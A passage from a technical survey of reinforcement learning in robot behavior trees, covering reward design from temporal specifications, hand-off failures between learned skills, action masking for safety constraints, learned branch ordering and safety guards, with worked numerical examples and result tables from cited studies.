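Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a link between the reward and the probability of success. Let *U* be the final score of a run times α, plus its safety penalties, which are negative. With γₛ = 1, the total reward of a run equals *U* minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. A run that violates the tree has a *U* of at most 0. If *U*\* is the highest value that any run can reach, then

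P(success) ≥ E[*U*] / *U*\*,

where E[*U*] is the policy's average. The reason is that failed runs add nothing to the average and successful ones add at most *U*\* each.

On the plane with hazards, the goal leaf cannot score above 0.5, so with α = 5 no run scores above 2.5. A policy with an average *U* of 2 therefore succeeds at least 80% of the time. But a policy that always avoids the hazard and stops 0.4 from the goal succeeds every time with an average *U* of only 0.5, for which the bound guarantees only a 20% success rate.

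In a deterministic world with finitely many actions, a policy that maximizes the reward satisfies the tree if some run with a positive *U* exists from almost every start. The proof of this does not cover the plane, whose acceleration can take any value in a range.

When outcomes are random, the policy with the highest expected reward may not be the most reliable one, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge. Suppose α = 1 and one policy succeeds 90% of the time with a score of 1 and otherwise scores just below 0, for an average of about 0.9. Another policy always succeeds, but with a score of 0.1. Training to maximize the average score would favor the first policy. The reliable policy would have the higher average only if the first policy's failures averaged below −8.

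A designer could cap positive scores at 0.1, so that extra margin adds no reward. The reliable policy would then score 0.1 and the other at most 0.09. The cap would also remove the incentive to stay farther from danger than the formula requires.

Scores also depend on units. For the battery robot, the score for "always above 20% charge" is compared with the score for "eventually within 0.5 m of the goal". A drop to 15% scores −5 if charge is measured in percent and −0.05 if it is measured as a fraction. Stopping 1 m from the goal scores −0.5, so the battery violation counts ten times as much as missing the goal with percentages and a tenth as much with fractions.

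The best settings in the experiments also did not match the theory. The bound applies to a total discounted with γₛ, which was 1, but PPO used a discount of 0.995. When Krsmanović and Finkbeiner set both to 0.995, as the proof requires, success on the plane with hazards fell from 0.64 to zero. This may be because the final score of a 300-step episode then counts for only 22% of its value, while early safety penalties count almost in full.

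Computing the scores is also slow. The exact method takes time proportional to the cube of the run's length, because it considers every cut of every stretch. Schirmer and colleagues offer faster approximations, such as checking only some of the time steps.

### Letting the designer set the payments

A designer can assign a fixed reward to each leaf instead of using scores. *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) translates the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. When the agent satisfies a leaf, a token moves on and the agent receives the leaf's reward. For the task "reach *b*, then stay there", the designer might assign 0.75 to reaching *b* and 0.25 to staying. Units no longer matter, but the agent gets no reward for getting closer to *b*.

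In this design, a violated leaf can restart, so the agent loses some reward but can try again. As a result, the net can report success on a run that violated the specification. For example, if the leaf is "always *a*" and *a* holds for two steps, fails for one and then holds again, the restarted leaf accepts the rest of the run. Schmeil and colleagues prove that the net and the tree agree if no leaf can be permanently violated, a condition that excludes formulas such as "never enter the fire".

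### Rewards from repaired demonstrations

The tree can also supply examples of good runs. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) starts with recorded runs, some of which violate the tree. An optimization program replaces each faulty run with one that satisfies the tree, obeys a simplified model of the robot's motion and stays as close as possible to the original. The repair method comes from *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025), where it repaired runs with more than 25,000 entries in under ten minutes.

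The learning robot then earns more reward the closer it is to a position from the repaired runs, and loses some if it strays beyond a set distance from all of them. Puranic and colleagues add this guidance as a potential difference. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues shows that such a term leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The tree's score still provides the main reward, so the reward still favors large margins.

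They tested the method in simulated driving tasks with randomly placed obstacles, using 50 demonstrations from an agent trained without any penalty for hitting obstacles. With one robot, agents trained with their method and with an expert-designed reward both reached the goal in all 100 test episodes, with similar amounts of obstacle contact. With two robots, both also succeeded every time, but their method led to 47% less obstacle contact.

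These tests count a run as successful if the robots reach the goal, but the tree also requires them to avoid collisions throughout. Since the costs were not zero, some successful runs probably violated the tree. Puranic and colleagues note that a few layouts may have left no clear path. They also note that the guidance does not account for the current layout, so a position that was safe in one demonstration may contain an obstacle in the next episode.

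## What goes wrong when a tree switches between learned policies?

Trained leaves still have to work together. The tree can interrupt a leaf at any tick, and the next leaf starts wherever the last one left the robot. For example, a warehouse robot may be carrying a box to a shelf when a forklift approaches, and a higher-priority leaf takes over to move it out of the way.

When the evading leaf preempts Move in mid-motion, it has to cope with a robot that is moving fast with its arm extended. Once the forklift is far enough away, Move resumes, drives straight back toward it and triggers the evading leaf again. This branch oscillation also kept the battery robot at its charger. The evasion may instead end in a narrow gap between two shelves, where none of Move's training episodes began, so how Move will behave there is unknown. This is distribution shift, a mismatch between the states in which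 a policy learned and those in which it runs.

Oscillation between leaves and failures in unfamiliar states need different remedies. A tree can switch back and forth between two leaves in states that both have trained on thousands of times, while a leaf in an unfamiliar state may stall without any switching.

### Interruptions that spoil the training data

Preemption can do damage during training. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found this in simulated football, in *Embedding multi-agent reinforcement learning into behavior trees with unexpected interruptions*. Their tree controls a team of eleven and divides the game into sub-tasks according to where the ball is. A learned policy for several players handles one sub-task, and hand-written rules handle the others.

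A higher-priority rule can interrupt a player's learned sub-task, for example to make the player defend the penalty area. The learning program still computes and stores an action for that player, even though the simulator executed the rule's action. The stored data therefore pair the result with an action the player never took, and the errors accumulate in the policy's estimates of future reward.

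Li and colleagues therefore record which players the learned policy actually controlled at each step, and leave the others out of the calculation. With two learning algorithms, this raised the training reward in every sub-task they tried, about doubling it in one. The effect on matches was smaller. The learned sub-tasks improved the win rate over the hand-written tree by an average of 1.7% and 3.6% without the correction, and 2.8% and 4.6% with it.

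Interrupted steps that earned no reward also receive a small bonus, which could make interruptions slightly rewarding. The correction cleans the data but does not prepare a player for the position it is in after an interruption. With a single robot and one running leaf, the program can avoid the false data altogether by recording only the ticks in which that leaf runs.

### Leaves that start in unfamiliar states

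Robotics researchers study the same hand-off problem under the name skill chaining, where a skill is a policy for one step of a task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the minimum requirement that the states in which one skill ends overlap with those in which the next can begin. This requirement is weak because a chain with a 1% overlap meets it but will still nearly always fail.

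A tree runs a leaf only when its preconditions hold, but they can hold in scenes unlike those the leaf's policy was trained on. A condition checks one or two facts, while a policy that works from camera images reacts to everything in view. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts a potato into a bowl and then has to move the bowl to a cabinet. The potato doesn't affect whether the robot can move the bowl, but the policy for moving it was trained only with an empty one.

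They changed one irrelevant detail of this kind in each of 44 simulated tasks and tested four policies trained on demonstrations. The policies' average performance dropped by 67%, 35%, 34% and 54%. Training on a larger and more varied set of demonstrations did not solve the problem.

Losses in success rate at each switch compound over a chain of skills. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested ten chains of three skills from the same benchmark, chosen because they failed most often. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average from their usual starting states. In the chains, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three. If switching had not reduced the success rates, about 55% of runs would have completed all three.

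To find out what had shifted, they let the simulator put parts of the scene back in their original places whenever a skill stalled:

| What the simulator reset | Runs that completed all three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and objects that the next skill does not handle | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

The first row comes from a separate, smaller run, so it differs from the 7.6% above. Most of the trouble came from drawers that an earlier skill had left open and from objects it had moved. The arm's position mattered little, but the benchmark returns the arm to its home position between skills. A behavior tree that preempts a leaf in mid-motion does not, so this result is weak evidence about how much the arm's position matters there.

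All eight attempts failed from a state that an earlier skill had left behind, while at least one of eight always succeeded from a normal start. A fallback node that keeps ticking a stalled leaf would do no better than these repeated attempts.

Wagh and colleagues then built a system that notices a stall from camera images, moves the drawer back with a learned controller and restarts the skill. They also trained the skills further on the states that this repair produces. Full-chain success rose to 26.5%, compared with 12.9% when the robot only returned its arm to the home position and tried again. On a real arm, the robot recovered from 3 of 21 failed attempts with the repair step and from none of 19 without it, but these samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

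The repair lowered success in some chains where the next skill operates the drawer, because closing the drawer undoes that skill's work. In two such chains, success fell from 30% to 21% and from 20% to 10%. A "drawer closed" check in a behavior tree could cause the same problem, and the tree may then oscillate between closing and opening the drawer.

### Making one leaf's end fit the next one's start

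*LodeStar* (2025) describes two main ways to prevent "hand-off" failures, a term used in its literature review. Developers can train each skill on the states where the previous skill ends, or use rewards to bring those end states closer to states that the next skill can handle.

Rietz and colleagues take the first route when they train leaves in the order of the task. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) measured how well this works in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*. A simulated arm learned to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. After training each skill, they ran it 500 times, saved the simulator's full state at every success, and started the next skill's training episodes from those states.

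The complete chain succeeded in 86% of 450 test runs, and each skill's success rate was less than three percentage points lower in the chain than alone. A single policy for the whole task averaged 91%, but it needed about 292,000 training steps, compared with 195,000 for the chain, and one of its fifteen training runs produced a policy that never succeeded.

The saved states all come from successes. In a behavior tree, a leaf can also start after a preemption, with the arm halfway to the cube or the cube slipping out of the gripper, and this procedure doesn't train the leaf for those states. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training inside the running tree.

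A robot can also adjust the end of a skill while the skill is running. When a skill is nearly done, *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) samples several next movements from the current policy. The robot carries out the one that should bring it closest to where demonstrations of the next skill began. On three tasks with a real robot hand, this raised the number of complete successes from 3 to 16 in 60 trials. The skills' separate success rates would allow about 30%, close to the 27% achieved, so most of the remaining failures happened within the skills.

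The method compares only the position of the arm and hand, so it would miss an open drawer. *AtomBridge* (2026) leaves the policies unchanged and inserts a movement between them that takes the robot to a state where the next task can begin.

### The next leaf's value as a reward

At a hand-off, some of the states in which the next leaf can succeed are much better than others. A fixed reward on arrival does not train a Move leaf to reach the better ones. *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (Kartašev and Ögren, 2023) replaces the fixed reward with an estimate of how well the next leaf will do.

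In their introductory example, an agent has to leave a room by one of two doors and then walk to an object. The object is 2 steps from the upper door and 11 from the lower one. A leaf that learns only to leave the room as fast as possible takes the nearest door, although the upper door makes the whole trip shorter whenever reaching it takes fewer than nine extra steps.

The value *v*(*s*) of a state is the discounted reward that a policy can expect from that state on. For a single step from *s* to *s*′ with reward *r*, it satisfies

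*v*(*s*) = *r* + γ*v*(*s*′).

When a leaf is trained separately, its episode ends at the hand-off and the second term drops out. Kartašev and Ögren restore that term by giving the leaf a reward of *r* + γ*v*ₙ(*s*′) for the step that crosses the switching boundary, where *v*ₙ is the value function of the next leaf. The leaf's training problem then has the same optimal solution as the whole task has in that region.

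The proof assumes that the best way to do the whole task goes straight from the first leaf's region into the second's and stays there. A surveying robot that has to return to its charger several times violates this assumption. With more than two leaves, the designer starts with the last one and works backward. If the next leaf varies, the designer can add it to the state or average the value functions, weighting each by how often its leaf comes next.

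The method also works when the next leaf is a hand-written controller, because training can estimate the value of a controller without changing it. Kartašev and Ögren tested both cases with a simulated ball that has to push a box into a goal area. One leaf moves the ball to the box, and a second takes over near the box and pushes. They ran each combination for 10,000 episodes:

| Reward of the Move leaf on arrival | Push leaf | Success | Mean steps in successful runs |
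|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | learned | 95.20% | 248 |
| Value of the Push leaf | learned | 99.86% | 204 |
| Fixed | hand-written | 39.59% | 238 |
| Value of the Push leaf | hand-written | 96.69% | 276 |
| One learned policy for the whole task | | 98.76% | 192 |

The hand-written Push leaf was the same in both of its rows, but with the fixed reward it did worse as the Move leaf improved. Kartašev and Ögren explain that Move learned to arrive at high speed, so Push started from states that its simple controller could not handle. With the value estimate, Move arrived in states that Push could handle, and the share of failures fell from 60% to 3%.

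The value of Push is known only for states in which Push has run, so Move could learn to go to other states where the estimate is too high, much as a leaf exploits a loose postcondition. The training order is also a problem, because Move needs the value of Push, while Push needs starting states that come from Move. Kartašev and Ögren first trained both leaves with the fixed reward and then trained a new Move leaf with the value of Push.

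### Blocking actions that undo progress

Even with a better hand-off, a leaf can drop a box that an earlier leaf picked up. Rietz and colleagues prevent this with progress constraints, which remove such actions from the leaf's choices. The constraints come from the convergence theorem, which requires each leaf to stay inside its convergence set.

For each leaf, in the order in which the task progresses, the training program takes four steps:

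1. It works out the leaf's convergence set from the tree and gives every recorded state *x* a label *l*(*x*), which is positive inside the set.
2. It trains a neural network *Q*(*x*, *u*) to estimate whether the robot can still remain in the set after taking action *u* in state *x*.
3. It blocks every action with a negative *Q*, a technique called action masking.
4. It trains the leaf's policy on the remaining actions and adds the new experience to the data for the next leaf.

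The network in the second step learns to satisfy a feasibility Bellman equation from research on safe control:

*Q*(*x*, *u*) = (1 − γ)*l*(*x*) + γ min[*l*(*x*), max *Q*(*x*′, *u*′)],

where *x*′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions *u*′ available there. An ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards. Here the minimum keeps the worst label along the way, and the maximum assumes that the robot does its best from then on. *Q* therefore estimates how bad the worst future moment will be if the robot takes action *u* now. The term with 1 − γ makes the repeated updates settle on one solution, which approaches the exact worst case as γ approaches 1.

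Rietz and colleagues describe the label as a binary indicator that is 1 inside the convergence set, which cannot be right as printed. If the label is 0 outside the set, *Q* is never negative and the mask blocks nothing. Their program presumably uses a negative label outside the set or a stricter threshold.

A tree can use the same policy in two places. The warehouse robot uses Move both to reach the item and to carry it, but it has to avoid dropping the item only on the second trip. The program picks the constraint for the current operating region.

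The first leaf has no predecessor to supply data, so if it already has a constraint, such as keeping away from the forklift, the program needs recorded experience from elsewhere. Rietz and colleagues used 5 million steps from a robot without constraints, while training the policy itself took 100 million.

### When the harm comes later

Checking only whether the next state violates a condition is simpler but not enough. Rietz and colleagues show why with a point agent that moves on a plane toward a goal, past an unsafe area. A slope borders the area, and once the agent is on it, the agent slides in regardless of its actions. The tree's "Safe?" condition covers only the unsafe area, so a next-state check would allow the agent to step onto the slope.

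Stepping onto the slope violates no condition, and by the time a condition fails, the agent can do nothing about it. The feasibility equation passes the bad label back one step at a time, from the unsafe area to the action that led onto the slope, and the mask blocks that action.

The discount factor limits how far ahead of a violation this works. With labels of 1 inside the set and −1 outside, a state from which a violation is unavoidable in *n* steps gets a value of 1 − 2γⁿ. For γ = 0.99 this is negative only up to *n* = 68, so the top of a slope that takes longer to slide down would look safe.

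The slope also shows a weakness in deriving the constraint directly from the tree. Since "Safe?" returns Success on the slope, the slope belongs to the operating region of the Goal leaf and, by the theorem's formula, to its convergence set. No controller could keep that set invariant. The theorem applies only if the designer excludes the slope through the extra restriction *C̄*, which the network in effect learns from data.

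In this small world, leaves without constraints got stuck in a loop in which the Goal leaf drove up into the unsafe area and the Safe leaf drove back down. Leaves trained with a penalty also solved the task, but they needed about a million steps, while the constrained Goal leaf needed about 100,000 and never entered the unsafe area during its own training. The network had learned about the slope from the Safe leaf's earlier training, so the data from that training must have included some slides.

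### The warehouse results

The warehouse is a harder test. The robot observes 37 numbers, chooses among 6,250 actions and has to avoid a forklift whose motion it does not know in advance. Rietz and colleagues trained the leaves separately and ran the complete tree for 1,000 random episodes per method, in a combination of tasks that the leaves had not trained on:

| Training of the leaves | Success | Ran out of time | Failure | Episodes with a lost item | Episodes too close to the forklift |
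|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 3% | 19% | 54.55% | 37.66% |
| No constraints, mask added afterward | 44% | 31% | 25% | 0.20% | 34.37% |
| Penalty | 83% | 1% | 16% | 13.77% | 43.46% |
| Penalty, mask added afterward | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1.10% | 27.27% |
| Constraints during training | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 19.30% |

Without constraints, Move kept dropping the item, and the tree had to switch back to Grasp. Rietz and colleagues nearly eliminated this by adding the mask after training, but success fell by 34 percentage points, and timeouts accounted for 28 of those points. Even if the mask keeps a leaf inside its convergence set, the leaf may not finish within the theorem's time limit.

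Rietz and colleagues attribute the timeouts to leaves that relied on actions the mask now blocks, as they remark about the Place leaf, but this is a conjecture. The results for leaves trained with a penalty fit this explanation, because these leaves had already learned to avoid most violations and lost only one point when the mask was added.

Constraints also seemed to speed up learning. The Place leaf converged after about 13 million steps with constraints and about 22 million without. Rietz and colleagues think this is because the constrained policy no longer has to explore actions that release the box. They point out that the constrained leaf never failed during training, which fits their explanation but does not rule out others. Their claim that large penalties destabilize training is also an interpretation of the learning curves.

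Losing no items in 1,000 episodes is strong evidence that losses are rare, although a true rate of up to about 0.3% would be compatible with it. The robot violated the forklift condition much more often. Even with constraints during training, it came too close in 19.30% of episodes, roughly half the rate of the unconstrained leaves.

The robot controls its own suction cup, but the forklift can drive toward the robot whatever the robot does. Rietz and colleagues do not explain the remaining violations, though they name insufficient data for the feasibility networks as a general limitation.

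The network's training may also contribute. It minimizes squared error, so the network learns the average label for an action with uncertain results. With labels of 1 and −1, an action that leads to a violation on the next step with probability *p* gets a value of about 1 − 2*p*. The mask blocks it only if *p* is above one half, so an action with a 40% chance of bringing the robot too close to the forklift would pass. Requiring a value of at least 0.9 would limit the risk to about 5% per step, but it might leave the robot with no permitted action in a narrow aisle.

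## What changes when learning chooses the branch?

The remedies for bad hand-offs change the leaves but not the order of the branches, so the designer of a fallback node still has to know in advance which child should have priority. Sometimes no single order is right, for example when a walking robot needs one gait on snow and another on grass.

Isla rejected relevance scores for *Halo 2* because nobody could tune twenty of them by hand. Iovino and colleagues describe "utility fallbacks", which sort their children by a score that each subtree returns, but those scores still have to be written by hand or learned. Most of the experiments on learning them date from 2013 to 2021 and used games and small simulations, so they are more useful for showing how each rule behaves than for judging what current methods could achieve.

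### Ranking children by success rate

The simplest rule counts how often each child succeeds and tries the most successful one first. Hannaford, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation Results on Selector Adaptation in Behavior Trees*, tested it on a simulated robot with three gaits and three terrains. Each gait succeeded on 80% of steps on its own terrain and on 10% elsewhere. The robot walked the same course 250 times under each rule:

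| Rule for choosing the gait | Mean tries per course |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | 577 |
| Highest overall success rate first | 478 |
| Highest success rate on the present terrain first | 358 |
| Only the best gait for the terrain, from the start | 490 |
| Only the best gait for the terrain, after 25 training steps | 284 |

The last rule, which they call greedy, wins because a fallback node moves on to a worse child whenever the best one fails. With the right order, a successful step takes 1.65 tries on average, against 1.25 if the robot simply repeats the best gait. On a course of 216 steps this gives 356 and 270 tries, close to the measured numbers. (Hannaford and colleagues also give the length as 250 steps, which fits less well.)

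Without the training steps, the greedy rule can lock in a bad choice. If the best gait fails on its first try, its estimated success rate drops to zero. After a worse gait succeeds even once, its estimate stays above zero, and the node may never try the best gait again.

A success rate also doesn't measure cost. In a second simulation, the robot had to reach a fire 100 steps away, either by walking at a cost of 1 per step or by flying at a cost of 350. With a limit of 150 steps for the walk, the fixed-order tree walked on all 1000 trials, at an average cost of 245. The tree that ranked its children by success rate flew first on every trial, at a cost of 376.

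Dividing the success rate by the cost should have favored walking. With a limit of 120 steps, walking succeeds about half the time, which gives about 0.004 per unit of cost, compared with 0.0026 for flying. But the robot flew on 999 of 1000 trials under this rule, and Hannaford and colleagues do not explain why.

### Estimating what each child is worth

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates long-term reward instead of success. For each state *s* and action *a*, it stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes *a* in *s* and acts as well as possible afterward.

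*QL-BT* (Dey and Child, 2013) uses Q-values to rewrite a behavior tree. The program first trains on the task, then gives each action a lookup table of the states in which it has the highest positive Q-values. This table replaces the action's hand-written condition, so the action may run only in the states listed. The program then sorts the branches by the highest Q-value in each.

This sorting rule can choose the wrong branch because it compares the branches' values in their best states instead of their values in the present state. Suppose fleeing is worth 20 in its best state and 6 in the present state, while eating is worth 12 in its best state and 9 in the present state. If the present state is in both tables, the agent flees, although eating is worth more.

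The test was a game with 100 prey and 20 predators. Each prey agent had eight actions and perceived one of 1,024 states, which combined its health, its neighbors and its distances to food, shelter and predators. These are the averages at the end of 100 games:

| | Designer's tree | Q-values without a tree | Tree with learned conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey alive | 84.4 | 79.1 | 86.5 |
| Prey in a shelter | 27.4 | 8.8 | 47.0 |
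| Predators alive | 20.0 | 0.8 | 19.0 |

The rewritten tree sent more prey to shelters than the original but saved only about two more lives. Some of the improvement came from the reward table, which gave its highest reward, 15 points, for heading to a nearby shelter when weak and close to a predator. The number of sheltered prey is also a poor measure of safety for the agents without a tree, because they had killed nearly all the predators.

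A node can also keep the Q-values and compare them while it runs. Iovino and colleagues describe a 2016 method in which the fallback node runs the child with the highest Q-value. Fu, Qin and Yin report in *A Reinforcement Learning Behavior Tree Framework for Game AI* (2016) that their bot beat two standard opponents in the game test bed Raven.

### One update, by hand

An action in ordinary Q-learning takes one step, but a child of a fallback node may run for many ticks. Pereira and Engel handle this in their "learning composite node", whose actions are its children. After a child *o* has run for *k* ticks, from state *s* to state *s*′, the node updates its estimate:

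*Q*(*s*, *o*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *o*) + α[*r* + γᵏ max *Q*(*s*′, *o*′)].

Here *r* is the discounted reward collected during the *k* ticks, the maximum runs over all children *o*′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence.

In their burning building example, the agent's top node learns which behavior to run. The node receives −1 for each tick spent on a fire and +10 when the fire goes out. Suppose the fire lasts three ticks, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, the old estimate is 16 and the best child in the next state is worth 20.

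- The reward during the run is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2.
- The future is worth 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58.
- The new evidence is 6.2 + 14.58 = 20.78.
- The new estimate is 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 20.78 = 18.39.

With a single factor of γ in place of γ³, the evidence would be 24.2. Slow children would then look better than they are.

### Splitting the value along the tree

MAXQ, which Dietterich (2000) introduced in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, splits each Q-value in two. For a parent task *i* and a child *a*,

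*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*),

where *V* is the reward expected while the child runs and *C* is the reward expected afterward, until the parent's task is complete. If a warehouse robot drives both to fetch an item and to deliver it, both parents can share what the robot has learned about driving, and only *C* differs. The method with learned condition nodes that Iovino and colleagues cite, by Zhang and colleagues (2017), applies MAXQ to behavior trees.

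In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ with a simplified state for each subtask learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning. But the policy it learns is only "recursively optimal", which means that each subtask is solved as well as possible given how its child subtasks are solved, regardless of what comes next. Kartašev and Ögren's agent, which leaves the room by the nearest door, makes this kind of mistake.

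### Is a behavior tree a special case of options?

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a set *I* of starting states, a policy μ and a stopping rule β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Pereira and Engel state as a theorem that a behavior tree made of the usual nodes is a special case of options. Their proof matches the parts of a node to those of an option. Every node may start in any state, so the initiation set *I* contains all states. A fallback node stops when one child succeeds or all have failed, and its policy is to call the children in order. From this they conclude that Q-learning converges for nested learning nodes under the same conditions as for a single learner, and that higher-priority behaviors can interrupt a learning node "without problem".

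The match with options fails when a branch to the left preempts a Running child. Under the published definition, a learning composite node stops only when its child returns Success or Failure. A preempted child returns neither, so by that rule the option has not ended, even though another leaf now controls the robot.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) build on this theorem in *Mixed Deep Reinforcement Learning-behavior Tree for Intelligent Agents Design* and state the missing assumption that Running is a series of uninterrupted ticks. But their printed algorithm draws a new order of children at every tick, so it could interrupt a running child.

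The fix is to include interruption in the termination condition β. The option must also stop in every state outside the node's influence region, where the rest of the tree would send the ticks elsewhere. The initiation set *I* should likewise shrink to the influence region. The state must include any memory or flag that affects that region, such as the battery robot's charging flag.

Options can be interrupted. Sutton, Singh and colleagues (1998) prove in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* that an agent can gain by switching between given controllers before they finish. But their agent switches when another option has a higher value than continuing, whereas a behavior tree switches when a condition changes, whatever the values are. Preemption in a behavior tree may therefore lower the expected reward, as is often intended with a safety branch.

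The proof has two other gaps. Pereira and Engel count the parallel node among their core nodes, but that node ticks all its children at once, while an option's policy picks one at a time. Also, while a child is still learning, its parent estimates the value of a changing behavior, so the parent's estimates cannot settle before the child's do.

If the stopping rule includes interruption and the tree has no parallel nodes, the theorem applies to the tree and justifies the γᵏ in the update. It does not show that a tree with learned choices keeps the guarantees of a tree with fixed choices.

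### What a learned order gains and costs

Li, Wang and colleagues measured the gain most directly. Their simulated agent had to save a victim, put out a fire and catch a criminal, in any order. They averaged 32,000 test runs for each design:

| Design | Score (out of 100) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tree | 92.4 | 13.3 |
| One network for everything | 96.6 | 9.0 |
| Learned leaves, fixed order | 96.6 | 9.6 |
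| Learned leaves, learned order | 97.8 | 8.5 |

Learning the order saved about a second per run in the first task, which allowed any order. The second task required the agent to pick up an extinguisher before approaching the fire. There, the behavior tree kept a fixed sequence node and scored 94.3, compared with 71.3 for a single network trained with the same algorithm, PPO.

Pereira and Engel's two fire experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when learning chooses the branch. With a fixed order at the top and one learned leaf, the agent chose the right behavior every time. With a learned choice at the top, it was right 97.4% of the time for saving victims and 99.1% for the other two behaviors. The second experiment also had longer actions, and its figures include early trial and error, so they do not measure the error rate after training.

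### When the safety branch is one of the choices

Errors of one or two percent matter more when one of the children keeps the robot safe. In a fixed tree, a safety branch on the left takes priority over the other branches regardless of their value, but as a child of a learned node, it runs only if its estimated value is the highest. Pereira and Engel suggest such a node for a simulated animal, with "run from predators" next to "eat" and "rest".

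Suppose a delivery is worth 20 and a forklift approaches. Driving on carries a 5% risk of a collision, which costs 100 and ends the delivery, so its value is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14. Moving out of the way delays the delivery by 40 ticks, which reduces its value to 13.4 with γ = 0.99. The learned node therefore drives on. A larger penalty would reverse the choice, but the precedence of the safety branch would then depend on the size of the penalty, just as with penalties for a leaf.

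The estimates can also be wrong, especially in dangerous states that training rarely visits. Exploration adds to the risk during training. Dey and Child's agents picked a random action 30% of the time, so even with perfect estimates, an agent that should have fled would have done something else in about a quarter of its decisions.

Their lookup tables also leave out some states. The program drops all states with negative values and keeps only the better half of the rest. If every action in a desperate state has a negative value, fleeing may be the least bad one and still be missing from the table. Dey and Child found that agents sometimes reached states in no table, and added a branch that made them walk at random.

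Ranking by success rate can be even worse for a safety branch. The branch "if a forklift is near, move away" returns Failure whenever no forklift is near, which is most of the time. Its success rate falls toward zero, and the node moves it to last place. Conditioning the success rate on the forklift's distance avoids this, but the designer has to think of including that distance.

### Guards outside the learned node

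The simplest repair is to leave the safety branch out of the learned choice:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Safe from forklift?
│   └── Move away
└── Learned fallback
    ├── Deliver item
    ├── Charge
    └── Tidy shelf
```

The learned fallback receives ticks only while the left branch returns Success, so no value estimate can override the guard. Rietz and colleagues' warehouse tree also keeps its forklift check in a fixed position. If the check fails, the whole tree returns Failure, which triggers an emergency stop.

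The learned node still has to account for interruptions. Suppose the guard preempts a child after two ticks, runs for three and hands control back. The node cannot choose during the guard's three ticks, so it makes sense to count them as part of the child's run and set *k* = 5. If the child's two ticks each earned −1, the guard's ticks earned nothing and the next choice is worth 20, the evidence for the child's value is −1.9 + 0.9⁵ × 20 = 9.9, compared with 20.78 in the uninterrupted run above. Children that often trigger the guard therefore get lower values, and training steers the node away from them, but the node still cannot override the guard.

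### A fixed tree around a learning attacker

In some recent work, learning does not choose the branch. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, October 2026) uses a hand-built tree with a fixed order to train a simulated attacker on a computer network. The learned policy is outside the tree and picks the attacker's actions.

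The tree rewards the attacker for progress through four stages, from distracting the defender to disrupting a critical server, and gives the policy a label for the current stage. The label depends on the last leaf the tree executed, so the policy can affect it only by making progress in the network.

The simulated network has 13 hosts and servers. The study added two attacker actions that the existing defenders had never faced: flooding a machine with traffic, and a stealthy break-in with a 10% chance of detection in place of 95%. The researchers trained attackers against two strong defenders and measured the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server:

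| Defender | New actions | Standard reward | Tree reward | Tree reward and stage label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | none | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| KEEP | both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The tree's reward made most of the difference. The benefit of the stage label is less clear. Across all eight combinations of defender and new actions, the label helped in four, hurt in two and made no difference in two, and its effect was never larger than 0.06. Potteiger and colleagues report faster learning with the label on average, but each figure in the table comes from the best of four training runs, so the table doesn't show how much the runs varied.

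They then retrained KEEP against the new attackers and two older scripted ones. With both new actions available, the attacker's success fell from 0.63 to 0, and KEEP's average reward rose from −894 to −40. Its reward against the two older attackers dropped slightly, from −14.9 to −21.2 and from −16.8 to −18.8. KEEP had met all of these attackers in training, so the tests don't show how it would do against a new attacker trained to beat the retrained version.

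## How do safety guards in a tree compare with runtime shields?

A guard to the left of a learned node always has priority over it, but the guard can still act too late. A runtime shield is a separate component that checks each of a policy's actions before the robot carries it out, and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The guard responds to the robot's current state, while the shield checks the states the next action could lead to.

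### Guards in a tree

A guard is usually a fallback node with a condition and a recovery action, placed as the leftmost child of a sequence node so the tree rechecks it on every tick.

Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues designed such a tree for underwater vehicles, which are hard to recover when something breaks (*Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, 2018). On every tick, the tree checks whether the vehicle can ascend and descend, whether its actuators and propeller work, and whether it is leaking or too deep. If a check fails, the vehicle drops a weight and surfaces.

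As the vehicle rises, the water pressure falls and a leak may stop. The leak check would then pass again and the vehicle would resume its mission. An abort flag prevents this by staying on until somebody picks the vehicle up. The right recovery action also depends on the surroundings, because a vehicle under an ice shelf cannot surface directly.

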